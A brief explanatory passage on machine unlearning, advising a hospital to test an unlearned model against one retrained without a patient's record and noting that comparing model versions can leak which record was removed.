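Hacking knowledge comes from many documents, so it may be harder to remove than one patient's letter. Even so, a hospital that has used unlearning should compare the result with a model retrained without Anna's record, using the strongest attacks it can run on both. If the old version is public, the hospital should also be careful about releasing the new one, because comparing the two might reveal whose record it removed, just as comparing versions can reveal which records a hospital added.
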